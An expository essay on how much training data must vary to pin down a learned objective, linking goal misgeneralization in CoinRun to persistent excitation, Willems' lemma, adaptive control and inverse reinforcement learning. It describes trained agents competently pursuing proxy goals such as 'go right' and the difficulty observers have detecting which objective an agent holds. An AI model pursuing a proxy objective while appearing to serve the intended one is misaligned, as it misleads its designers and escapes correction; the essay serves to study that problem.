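# How much training data must vary to identify a learned objective

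## Why the same training data can fit several objectives

Engineers often train a computer program by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores cover a limited set of situations, and within that set two different aims may earn the same score. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. Software generated each training level afresh, so the levels varied a good deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore required the same moves and earned the same points.

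How much, and in what ways, must training situations vary before the scores fit only one objective? Control engineers have answered a closely related question about unknown machines, and much of their answer applies here.

CoinRun uses reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. The program learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *reward function* is the engineers' scoring rule, which assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. An *objective* is whatever standard a policy's behaviour serves. It has the same mathematical form as a reward function, but it need not be the one the engineers wrote. The *intended objective* is what the designers want the system to pursue, here reaching the coin. A *proxy* is another objective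 that is served by nearly the same behaviour on the training data, here reaching the right-hand end. "Pursue" means behaving in a way that does well by a standard across many situations, and doesn't imply that the system has wishes.

The *training distribution* is the set of situations a learner trains on and how often each occurs. An *environment* is a setting with its own rules or statistics in which someone gathers data. CoinRun with the coin always at the right is one environment, and CoinRun with the coin placed anywhere is another. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a trained program competently pursues a proxy in new situations. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from the failure caused by a badly written reward function, which a program can exploit to score well. A program that runs past the coin scores poorly even though the reward function is correct.

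Training can separate the two aims only if it includes a *distinguishing case*, a situation in which pursuing the proxy gives a worse result by the intended objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best by the proxy is also best by the intended objective. It is distinguishing if at least one of those policies falls short of the best intended result by more than a chosen amount C. The definition deliberately tests proxy-optimal policies against the intended objective, and not the reverse. For example, a version of CoinRun might continue after the coin is collected and place the coin in a corridor that every route to the right must cross. An agent seeking the coin might stop there, while an agent seeking the right-hand end would run on.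 Their behaviour differs, but the second agent has also collected the coin, so training gives it no reason to change.

### The engineers' version of the problem

*System identification* is a related field, which Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, describes as building mathematical models of dynamic systems from observed inputs and outputs. For example, an engineer who doesn't know a motor's exact characteristics might apply chosen voltages, measure the resulting speeds and ask whether only one model fits the records. In *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) start with a model class, a family of systems that they assume includes the true one, and collect every member that could have produced the same data. If that set contains only the true system, the data identify it. Otherwise, no analysis of those data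 alone can tell the remaining systems apart. Their extreme example is a record in which input and output are zero throughout, which reveals very little about the system. For linear systems with exact measurements, *Data-driven control of continuous-time systems* (2025) reduces the question of identification to whether a matrix built from the recorded states and inputs is invertible.

Similarly, we can treat training situations as inputs, rewards as outputs, and the objective behind the rewards as the unknown system. An objective is *identifiable* when no other candidate in the stated class fits the data equally well.

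### Two features and one reward

A stripped-down CoinRun makes the calculation short. Let each training episode end with two recorded features. The first, x1, is +1 if the agent reached the coin and −1 if it did not. The second, x2, is +1 if the agent reached the right-hand end and −1 if it did not. Each feature takes its two values equally often, and the two disagree with probability q. The true reward is r = x1. The candidate objectives are all the weighted sums

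r̂ = w1·x1 + w2·x2,

so the intended objective has weights (1, 0) and the pure proxy has weights (0, 1).

When q = 0, as in the original training levels, x2 = x1 in every episode, and the candidate reduces to r̂ = (w1 + w2)·x1. This equals the true reward in every episode exactly when w1 + w2 = 1, so a whole line of weight pairs fits the data perfectly. Some of these pairs are strange, such as (3, −2), which rewards getting the coin but penalises reaching the right-hand end.

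| Weights (w1, w2) | Coin and right end both reached | Coin only | Right end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| (½, ½) | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −2) | +1 | +5 | −5 |

At q = 0, training includes only the first column of scores and its mirror image, where the agent reaches neither. The candidate objectives differ in the other two columns.

For general q, the average squared error of a candidate is

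(1 − q)(w1 + w2 − 1)² + q(w1 − w2 − 1)².

The first term comes from episodes where the features agree, and the second from episodes where they disagree. When q = 0, the second term vanishes and the line of solutions remains. When q > 0, a perfect fit requires both brackets to be zero, which happens only at (1, 0).

Even at q = 0, the data establish that the weights sum to 1, so every candidate that fits the data scores outcomes correctly wherever the coin stays at the right-hand end. If the coin will never move, it does not matter which pair of weights is the true one. Van Waarde and colleagues build their framework around this kind of partial knowledge. Data can establish a property of a system without identifying the system, if every candidate that fits the data has that property.

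Whether the data identify the objective also depends on the class of objectives the modeller allows. A modeller who didn't consider the right-hand end, and allowed only multiples of x1, would find the objective perfectly identifiable at q = 0, but only because of that assumption. Adding a third feature for the wall beside the coin would give a plane of solutions instead of a line. This addition is realistic, since Langosco and colleagues point out that an attraction to tall, left-facing walls could also explain what their agent did.

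### Determined, acquired, detected

Discussions of learned goals tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the data determine the objective within a stated class, which the two-feature calculation answers. The second is whether the learner acquires that objective, and the third is whether an observer watching the trained program can tell which objective it acquired.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. Their example is a program that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" fit the labels equally well, but they diverge on code with flaws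 too subtle for the engineer to catch. Their lemma applies to training methods that may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and one that leads to much worse behaviour in new situations, such a method may output an agent that pursues the worse objective in those situations.

The lemma follows almost directly from its premises and depends mostly on the word "any". Real training methods have *inductive biases*, tendencies of the network and the training algorithm to settle on some of the solutions that fit over others. So the lemma establishes what training data cannot rule out, but not what a particular learner will do. Langosco and colleagues attribute most of the outcome in CoinRun to these biases, which favoured going right, so their agents generally ignored a coin that lay somewhere else. With a different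 bias, the same data could have produced an agent that sought the coin. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the acquisition of objectives as a problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations from its training history.

Conversely, a learner can miss an objective that the data determine. In the two-feature example with q = 0.01, only (1, 0) fits the data perfectly. But the pure proxy has an average squared error of only 4q = 0.04, on rewards with variance 1, so a training run that stops once the error drops below 0.05 can stop at the proxy.

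An observer has to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, and on the original training levels an agent that seeks the coin looks the same as one that moves right. To separate "move right" from "move to the wall", Langosco and colleagues tested their trained agent on new levels where it could pass through the end wall. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, which is strong evidence against the wall being its target. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions touching the wall. The agent's actions and its internal estimates therefore pointed to different proxies.

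An observer who knows an agent's goal may still fail to predict its behaviour, because the agent's beliefs are also unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments on its training population. They construct two internal models of the world that match every observation but differ on which treatment is better once patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. If the AI has also adopted a proxy, and the observer can assume nothing about how that proxy relates to the measured outcome, the AI's behaviour in training places no constraint on what it will prefer elsewhere.

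*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It notes that winning a tennis match and winning it by some margin are different goals, and argues that attributing a goal to a system measures only how well a chosen formal model fits that system. This is a fair warning about the list of candidate goals, which the observer has to supply, but it weakens the permeable-wall test less, because that test compared two stated hypotheses that predicted different behaviour.

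### Failure in principle and failure in practice

Data can fail to identify an objective in principle, when even infinitely many noise-free samples from the same source would leave several candidates. It can also fail only in practice, when the sample is too small or too noisy but enough data from that source would eventually identify the objective.

*Necessary and sufficient conditions for uniqueness of the minimum*, by Bazanella, Gevers and Bombois, distinguishes two reasons why identification can fail in principle. Sometimes the problem is how the modeller has written the candidates. In one of the paper's examples, two parameters, a and b, enter the model symmetrically, so swapping them gives the same model and no experiment could tell (a, b) from (b, a). In other cases the candidates really differ, but the experiment does not reveal the difference. Engineers used the word "identifiable"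 for both issues until around 1980. They then came to reserve it for the model's structure, and called data "informative" if the data could distinguish between different models.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same distinction for rewards. Unidentifiability is *representational* when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment. In their example, an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states behaves exactly like one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Only the units and the zero point differ, so failing to tell the two apart does no harm. Unidentifiability is *experimental* when the observed behaviour fits two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in another environment. The coin at q = 0 is an experimental case, because a few levels with the coin elsewhere would help to resolve the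 ambiguity, while even a billion more with the coin at the right-hand end would not.

Biologists who fit equations to cell data draw the distinction slightly differently. In Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), *On structural and practical identifiability*, a parameter is *structurally* non-identifiable when changes in other parameters can fully offset its effect on the model's output. It is *practically* non-identifiable when its confidence interval is infinite but further measurements of the same quantities would make it finite. According to *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), more informative data can fix the practical problem, but fixing the structural one requires changing the model or what the experimenter measures. *Observability, Identifiability and Epidemiology* (2020) counts inputs that vary too little as a practical problem,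 because the fault is in the data rather than the model. By that definition, the coin at q = 0 is a practical failure. By the test of infinite data, it is a failure in principle. That test is more useful here because it shows that collecting more of the same data will not help.

If q is positive but small, the training data can still fail to identify the objective. Suppose the coin and the right-hand end disagree in one episode per thousand. The chance that 1,000 training episodes contain no disagreement is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and in that case the same line of solutions fits the data as at q = 0. With 5,000 episodes the chance falls below 1 per cent. Noise in the recorded rewards increases the number of episodes needed. In an episode where the features disagree, the intended objective and the pure proxy predict rewards that differ by 2. If the recorded rewards have random errors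 with a standard deviation of 2, one such episode is only weak evidence for either objective. Averaging over 16 of them reduces the error to 0.5, a quarter of the gap, but at this q it takes about 16,000 episodes to collect 16 disagreements.

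## When inputs vary enough to determine a system's parameters

With two features, we can check the training data by counting the episodes in which the features disagree. This doesn't work with twenty unknowns, because the inputs may vary in nineteen directions and stay fixed in a twentieth that nobody checked. Control engineers check every direction at once with a condition called *persistent excitation*. According to Padoan, Scarciotti and Astolfi's *A geometric characterisation of persistently exciting signals generated by autonomous systems*, Åström and Bohlin introduced it in 1965 to ensure that estimates of an unknown system approach the true values as data accumulate.

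The condition applies most directly when the output y(t), measured at time t, has the form

y(t) = φ(t)ᵀθ + noise.

Here θ is a column of d unknown constants, the *parameters*, and φ(t) is a column of d known quantities, the *regressor*. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, so φ(t)ᵀθ is the sum of the known quantities, each multiplied by its parameter. In the CoinRun example the regressor is (x1, x2), the parameters are (w1, w2) and the output is the reward.

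Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025), in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, call a signal persistently exciting if there are positive numbers α and T such that, for every time t,

φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ + φ(t+1)φ(t+1)ᵀ + … + φ(t+T)φ(t+T)ᵀ ≥ αI.

Each term φφᵀ is an *outer product*, a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th component of φ times the j-th. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sign ≥ between matrices means here that for every direction, written as a vector z of length 1, the squares of zᵀφ over the window from t to t+T add up to at least α. T sets the length of the window and α sets the minimum amount of variation, and the same T and α must work for every t. Each outer product covers only one direction, so a window needs at least d time steps to cover all d directions.

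If the condition fails, there are arbitrarily long stretches of data that barely vary along some direction z. Adding a multiple of z to θ then barely changes the predicted outputs, so we can't tell from those stretches which value of θ is right.

The words "for every t" rule out variation that dies away. Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider a linear model fitted by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the prediction error. If all the measurements shrink by a fixed factor at every step, the prediction error still goes to zero, but the parameters can settle at wrong values. For example, suppose there is one parameter, the first step removes half of the error in it, and the measurements halve each time. The correction depends on the square of the measurement, so the next steps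 remove an eighth of the remaining parameter error, then a thirty-second, and so on. About 42 per cent of the original parameter error never goes away, but the prediction error still vanishes because the measurements shrink towards zero.

A training set usually has no meaningful order in time, so an average suits it better than a moving window. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) requires the average of φφᵀ over the first n observations to stay above some fixed positive definite matrix for all large n. Even in CoinRun, if each episode is an independent random draw, a run of T+1 episodes without a disagreement will eventually occur, however large T is. The moving-window condition therefore fails at any q below 1, even when the average condition holds. Such gaps hurt a learner that uses each observation once and discards it, but a learner that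 stores its observations can keep using the good ones. *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation* (2025) relies on this, requiring the system to be well excited only for a finite period, whose data the learner keeps.

### The two features again

The *second-moment matrix* of the two features is the average of φφᵀ. Its diagonal entries are 1, because x1² and x2² always equal 1. Both off-diagonal entries are the average of x1·x2. This product is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they disagree, which happens on a fraction q of inputs, so its average is 1 − 2q.

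The eigenvalues of this matrix measure the variation along two directions. Along (1, 1), where both weights rise together, the eigenvalue is 2 − 2q. Along (1, −1), where one weight rises as the other falls, it is 2q. The smaller eigenvalue is the *excitation level*, which is 2q as long as q is at most one half. At q = 0 the level is zero, and there is no variation along (1, −1). The line of solutions runs in this same direction, through the intended objective (1, 0) and the pure proxy (0, 1), which differ by (1, −1).

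The excitation level also governs precision. Suppose the recorded rewards contain independent errors with standard deviation σ, and we estimate the weights from N episodes by least squares. The variance of the estimated w1 − w2 is then

σ²/(Nq).

When the features disagree, an episode's reward is either w1 − w2 or w2 − w1, plus an error. There are about Nq such episodes, so averaging their measurements of w1 − w2 gives an estimate with a variance of about σ²/(Nq). Episodes in which the features agree contribute nothing to this estimate. They can be used to estimate w1 + w2, with a variance of about σ²/(N(1 − q)).

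| q | Excitation level | Standard deviation of w1 + w2 | Standard deviation of w1 − w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

These figures are for σ = 1 and N = 1,000. Since w1 − w2 is 1 for the intended objective and −1 for the pure proxy, the gap between them is about nine standard deviations even at q = 0.02. About twenty disagreements are therefore easily enough to distinguish these two candidates, though not to estimate the weights to two decimal places. The level is highest at q = 0.5, but the best q also depends on how difficult or expensive the disagreements are to arrange.

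Low excitation also slows learning. Borghesi and colleagues note that, for several standard estimation schemes, the parameter error is guaranteed to shrink exponentially if and only if the inputs are persistently exciting. In our example, with q = 0.02 and a step size of 0.5, each step of gradient descent reduces the error in w1 + w2 to 2 per cent of its previous size, but the error in w1 − w2 only to 98 per cent. After 100 steps, 13 per cent of the error in the difference remains. At q = 0.5, both errors halve at every step.

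### How many unknowns an input can reveal

Often the regressor consists of recent values of a single input. A *two-tap filter* is the simplest case with two unknowns:

y(t) = b1·u(t−1) + b2·u(t−2).

If the input u is always 1, every output equals b1 + b2, and no number of measurements can separate the coefficients. The coin at q = 0 has the same problem. If the input is instead a sinusoid that repeats every four steps (1, 0, −1, 0), the outputs include b2 and −b1 individually, so we can read off both coefficients.

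An input is persistently exciting *of order n* if the column of its n successive values is persistently exciting. Such an input can separate n coefficients in a filter of this kind. KTH's lecture slides *Fundamental Properties* give the order of some common inputs. A step, which switches on and stays on, has order 1. The order of a sum of sinusoids is the number of lines in its spectrum. An ordinary sinusoid has two lines, at plus and minus its frequency, so each one adds two to the order. White noise, which is unpredictable from one step to the next, is persistently exciting of every order. For short records, Yang and Lee (2026) prove in *A note on input signal generators* that T values drawn at random from an interval almost surely reach the highest order possible for that length, which is (T+1)/2 rounded down.

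The order counts the directions in which the input varies, but doesn't measure how much it varies in each. A sinusoid that repeats every 100 steps also has order 2, but its successive values are nearly equal. Its excitation level for the two-tap filter is about 0.001, compared with 0.5 for the sinusoid that repeats every four steps, so the estimate of b1 − b2 has a standard deviation about 22 times as large.

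Systems whose output also depends on past outputs need more varied inputs. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives an example of two different systems that respond identically to a constant input and differently at every other frequency. This can happen if one system adds half of its previous output to its input, and another adds 0.8 of its previous output to 0.4 of its input. With a constant input of 1, both settle at 2. In general, an input of order nb + nf is enough to determine the parameters of a model with nb coefficients on past inputs and nf feedback coefficients, as long as the engineer doesn't choose the input based on the output.

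### Exciting the inside of a system from the outside

An engineer chooses a machine's inputs, but the regressor may include internal quantities, such as speeds or temperatures, that respond to those inputs. Borghesi and colleagues treat *persistent excitation* as a property of the regressor, and they call an input *sufficiently rich* for a given system and starting state if it makes the regressor persistently exciting.

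These results apply to stable linear systems with n internal states and m inputs, in which the inputs can move every state. Stacking n successive values of the inputs gives a column of nm entries. If this column is persistently exciting in all nm directions, the internal state is persistently exciting too, but the state can be persistently exciting only if the column is so in at least n directions. With a single input, nm equals n, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient. The condition is the same for every system of this kind, so an engineer can choose the input before knowing the system. For the states and inputs to be persistently exciting together, the column must hold n + 1 successive values. The sufficient number of directions then becomes (n+1)m, and the necessary number becomes n + m.

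Varied inputs are necessary because the state of a stable system is approximately a weighted sum of recent inputs, so the state can't vary in more directions than those inputs do.

With several inputs, there is a gap between the thresholds, and the outcome within it depends on how each input enters the system. Borghesi and colleagues simulated a system with seven states and three inputs, and fed it five sinusoids spread over the inputs. Eight successive values of the three inputs form a column of 24 entries. This column varied in only ten directions, yet the seven states and three inputs together were persistently exciting. The researchers also constructed an input that was fully exciting over seven successive values but failed to make the states and inputs persistently exciting, so the sufficient condition does need the eighth value.

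Borghesi and colleagues describe the cases in between with *partial persistent excitation*. A signal with d components is partially persistently exciting of degree d′ if d′ independent combinations of its components form a persistently exciting signal. The CoinRun features have degree 1 at q = 0. If q = 0.5 and we add a third feature for touching the end wall, which always takes the same value as the feature for the right-hand end, the degree is 2 out of 3. We can then tell from the data that the coin has weight 1 and that the other two weights add up to zero, but not what those two weights are. For example, the weights (1, 0, 0) and (1, 5, −5) both fit.

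### Willems' fundamental lemma

In 2005 Jan Willems and colleagues proved a result about finite records that much of data-driven control now uses. A record of T successive inputs can be arranged in a *Hankel matrix* of depth k, whose columns are all the stretches of k successive inputs, each starting one step after the last. For this result, the record is persistently exciting of order k if no row of the matrix is a linear combination of the others. The condition applies only to that record and does not require the inputs to keep varying afterward.

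*A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2025) states the lemma for a linear system with n states and m inputs that is *controllable*, meaning that suitable inputs can steer it from any state to any other. If the recorded input is persistently exciting of order n + L, then every input–output sequence of length L that the system could produce is a linear combination of the length-L segments of the record. The record must contain at least (n + L)(m + 1) − 1 samples. For a system with two states and one input, and sequences of length 3, the order is 5 and the minimum is nine samples.

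An engineer with those nine samples can predict the system's response to any input over three steps by recombining pieces of the record, without estimating any parameters. The guarantee covers the system's external behaviour, so different internal descriptions of it remain possible. It also assumes that the measurements are exact and the system is linear. The original proof described systems only by the signals they can produce. *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (2022) proves the result directly for systems described by internal states.

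Shakouri and colleagues show that for any input below order n + L, there is a controllable system with n states and a starting state for which the record does not determine all sequences of length L. A less varied input therefore cannot work for every such system, but it can be enough for a particular one. In their example with two states, the three inputs 1, 0, 0 determine all sequences of length 1, although an input of the required order would have at least five samples.

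Yang and Lee relax the condition differently, by ignoring rare exceptions. They show that for almost all systems with one input and one output, and almost all starting states, an input of order n + 1 can replace one of order 2n + 1. With n = 2, this means a constant plus one sinusoid instead of a constant plus two sinusoids. This helps when the system's parameters have no special relationship to the input, but it is less reassuring for CoinRun, where the level generator imposed such a relationship.

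*On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) weakens both assumptions. Without controllability, the record still covers every sequence that starts in a certain subspace of states. The required order can also fall below n + L for systems whose internal dynamics have enough repeated structure. The paper notes an earlier extension of the lemma in which several short records can replace one long record if together they are exciting enough. This extension suits training in episodes better than the original lemma does.

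### Good tracking with the wrong parameters

An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own parameters while it operates a machine, so that the machine's output follows a desired path. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) writes the output error in the simplest case as

e(t) = (θ − θ*)ᵀφ(t),

where θ* is the correct set of parameters and θ the current one. The error is zero when θ equals θ*, but it is also zero whenever the difference between them is at right angles to the regressor. If the regressor always points the same way, many wrong parameter settings produce no error at all.

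Suppose a motor's speed x changes at the rate −x + u, where u is the control signal, and the engineer wants it to change at the rate −2x + 2r, where r is the target speed. The controller sets u = θx + kr and adjusts the two gains, θ and k. The correct gains are θ = −1 and k = 2, but with θ = 0 and k = 1 the motor also settles at any constant target. Once it has settled, x equals r, so only the sum of the gains affects the control signal, and both pairs add up to 1. The error is then zero, so the controller stops adjusting the gains. If the target then jumps, the motor with the wrong gains responds half as fast as it should, and its speed falls behind the desired path by up to a quarter of the jump.

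*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* stresses that a controller can track its target well, with all signals bounded, long before it learns the system's parameters, and even if it never does. When the target jumps, the error returns and the controller resumes its corrections. An agent can likewise score well in training with the wrong objective. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that goes right collects every coin, just as the motor holds every constant speed. But if engineers stop training the agent before they deploy it, nothing corrects it when the coin is placed elsewhere.

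The difficulty has also arisen in flight tests. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a NASA and Boeing programme that flew a modified F-15B fighter with a neural network in its control system between 2006 and 2008. The engineers changed the network's inputs during the trials, partly because the original inputs were too strongly correlated with one another. Emami and colleagues also warn that a common design, in which one network estimates the total error in the aircraft's model as a single term, may train poorly when the inputs don't vary enough.

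In some systems, no reference motion varies the inputs enough to determine every parameter. In *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020), several robots move one object together, each adjusting its own parameters. The tracking error goes to zero, but no reference motion can make the combined regressor persistently exciting. With enough variation, the average of the robots' parameter errors converges to zero, but the individual errors may not.

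### From control systems to trained programs

To compare these results with training, we have to say what corresponds to what.

| | Identifying a machine | Fitting a reward | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressor | Recent inputs and outputs | Features of the situation | Signals entering each layer |
| Parameters | The machine's coefficients | Weights on the features | Connection weights in every layer |
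| Noise | Sensor errors and disturbances | Errors in the recorded rewards | Errors in the rewards, and random sampling of situations and actions |
| Error that can vanish | Prediction or tracking error | Error in predicted reward | Shortfall from the best training score |

This requirement applies most directly to a program that learns to predict rewards. A policy only has to choose actions that score well, so a disagreement between features helps identify its objective only when the possible objectives favor different actions.

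If two objectives give the same scores on all the training data, no learner can tell them apart from those scores. Sufficiently varied data is guaranteed to leave only one possible objective only under conditions that neural networks do not meet.

Linearity is the most obvious of these conditions. The formula for the tracking error applies only when the output is a weighted sum of the parameters. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* reports that many control researchers who use deep networks adjust only the last layer, which keeps the output linear in the adjusted parameters, and that very few have proved convergence when the hidden layers change too. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* that this is difficult because many parameter settings in a multilayer network can produce the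 same output, so errors in one layer can cancel errors in another and leave no prediction error. They prove convergence by combining persistent excitation with damping (a steady pull on the parameters) and requiring each layer's mapping to be smoothly invertible. This is a strong requirement, because a layer that compresses many signals into a few has no inverse.

For learned objectives, though, some of this ambiguity is harmless, like the choice of units for a reward. The data only need to determine the function that the network computes, and they can do so even if they leave most of its weights undetermined.

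The theory also takes the regressor as given, but in a network each layer's regressor is the previous layer's output, which changes during training. Nar and Sastry prove that in deep networks without nonlinear units and with a single output, trained with a penalty on large weights, every layer's weight matrix ends up with rank 1. The signals inside the network then vary in only one direction, however varied the training data. Nar and Sastry conclude that adding data is not an effective way to keep the inner weights excited, and connect this to how tiny changes to an input can cause a network to make errors. A network can still learn the right objective from varied data. With the coin at q = 0.5, for example, a linear network of this kind could have rank 1 in every layer and still respond only to the coin, if the one remaining direction is the coin feature.

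For networks with one hidden layer of simple nonlinear units, Nar and Sastry can bound how sharply the trained network's output changes with its input if the training examples that activate each hidden unit vary in every direction. A training set may vary in every direction as a whole without meeting this condition for a particular unit. The loss function also matters. With the cross-entropy loss common in classification, an example that the network already classifies correctly soon stops influencing the weights, so its excitation doesn't persist even though the example stays in the training set.

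The usual penalty on squared weights can supply the missing variation artificially. Nar and Sastry point out that it has exactly the same effect as adding one imaginary measurement per parameter, each with an output of zero. The penalty removes the zero eigenvalue, so there is always a unique answer, but it contains no information about which feature the designers cared about. In the coin example at q = 0, the answer approaches (½, ½) as the penalty becomes small, which gives the right-hand end as much weight as the coin.

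Even an ideal input can't compensate for a wrong model class. KTH gives an example in which the output depends on its previous value, the previous input and a random disturbance that partly carries over from one step to the next. The fitted model omits the carry-over. The input is white noise, which provides enough excitation, yet the estimates converge to a wrong value. Suppose the true dependence on the previous output is 0.5, half of each disturbance carries over, and the input and the disturbance are equally strong and have equal direct effects. The estimate then tends towards 0.64. Within this model, the wrong value also predicts better than the true one, so the prediction error doesn't reveal the mistake. Similarly, if a modeller leaves a feature out of a reward model, the remaining features take on part of its weight wherever they correlate with it.

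The last condition is that errors in the rewards are unrelated to the features, as the variance σ²/(Nq) assumes. Suppose a grader's scores are on average 0.3 too high when the agent reaches the right-hand end and 0.3 too low when it does not. For any q between 0 and 1, the estimated weights then converge to (1, 0.3). More variation makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it. The calculation also treats q as fixed, but an agent's actions affect which situations it meets, so q can fall as the agent learns.

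## What behaviour in one or more environments reveals about a reward function

The conditions in the previous section apply when someone can record rewards, or another output that depends directly on the unknown parameters. Often an observer sees only what an agent does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to recover a reward function from behaviour that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. The agent may be a person demonstrating a task or an already trained program. The method is used to infer which objective an agent's behaviour serves, not to predict which objective a learner will acquire.

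Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the actions of an optimal controller reveal the costs it minimises. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. They wanted to predict how people would choose after a change in policy, so finding a reward that reproduced past choices was not enough. An engineer who wants to predict what a trained agent will do outside training faces the same problem.

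### Why one environment leaves the reward open

An agent moves between *states* by taking *actions*. The environment's *dynamics* are the fixed probabilities that each action leads to each possible next state. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1.

If an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour reveals little about its reward function. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Cao and colleagues therefore study *entropy-regularised* agents, which receive a bonus for varying their actions. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how unpredictable the actions are. These agents take every action sometimes and better actions more often, so their action frequencies show how much better one action is than another.

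Let V(s) be the total that the agent can expect from state s onward, discounted and with bonuses included. If π(a|s) is the probability that an optimal agent takes action a in state s, then

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·(average of V over the next state).

A long enough record of behaviour gives the observer both π and the dynamics, and we can suppose that γ and λ are known, so V is the only unknown left in the formula. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of V, the formula gives a reward for which the observed behaviour is optimal. The reward therefore has one free number per state. Counting gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward function consists of |S|·|A| numbers, but behaviour supplies only |S|·(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

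A world with two rooms shows how much this can matter. The agent can "stay" in its room or "swap" to the other one. Let λ = 1, and compare two rewards:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap from room 1 to room 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in room 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap from room 2 to room 1 | 0 | −9 |

When γ = 0.9, the agent takes each action half the time under either reward, because every plan is equally good. Under reward B, staying in room 1 for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as leaving at once and staying in room 2. Going back to room 1 gives a reward of −9, which cancels the value of being there one step later (0.9 × 10 = 9).

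When γ = 0.5, reward A still gives even odds. But under reward B, staying in room 1 for ever is now worth only 2, while leaving is worth 10. The agent leaves room 1 about 98 per cent of the time and stays in room 2 about 98 per cent of the time. An observer who had watched it only at γ = 0.9 could not have predicted this.

Cao and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a randomly generated world with ten states and five actions. They fitted rewards to the exact action probabilities of one optimal agent, starting from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the agent's behaviour almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. More data on that behaviour could not have helped, because the fits already used the exact probabilities.

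Many algorithms get a single answer by adding an assumption. Cao and colleagues point out that the popular maximum-entropy methods in effect take V to be the same in every state, as if the agent did not look beyond the current step. In the two rooms at γ = 0.9, that assumption gives reward A even if the true reward is B. Assuming that the reward depends only on the room, not on the action, gives the same wrong answer. This second assumption does let a single agent's behaviour identify the reward up to a constant, but only because it excludes reward B.

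### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. Four of these changes matter most here.

| Change to the reward | Behaviour stays the same for | Behaviour can change for |
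|---|---|---|
| Multiply it by a positive number | Agents that always take the best action | Entropy-regularised agents with a fixed λ |
| Add a constant at every step | Tasks that never end | Tasks that the agent can shorten or prolong |
| Potential shaping | Any dynamics, with the same discount factor | A different discount factor |
| Redistribution over next states | The same dynamics | Different dynamics |

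Doubling every reward makes an entropy-regularised agent act less randomly, because the bonus for varied actions stays the same. An observer who knows λ, the weight on that bonus, can therefore infer the scale of the reward from the agent's behaviour.

In a task that never ends, an extra point per step adds 1/(1 − γ) to the value of every plan, where γ is the discount factor, so it doesn't change which plan is best. But in CoinRun, reaching the coin ends the level. With no time limit and γ = 0.99, an extra point per step would be worth 100 to an agent that never touched the coin, while the coin is worth 10.

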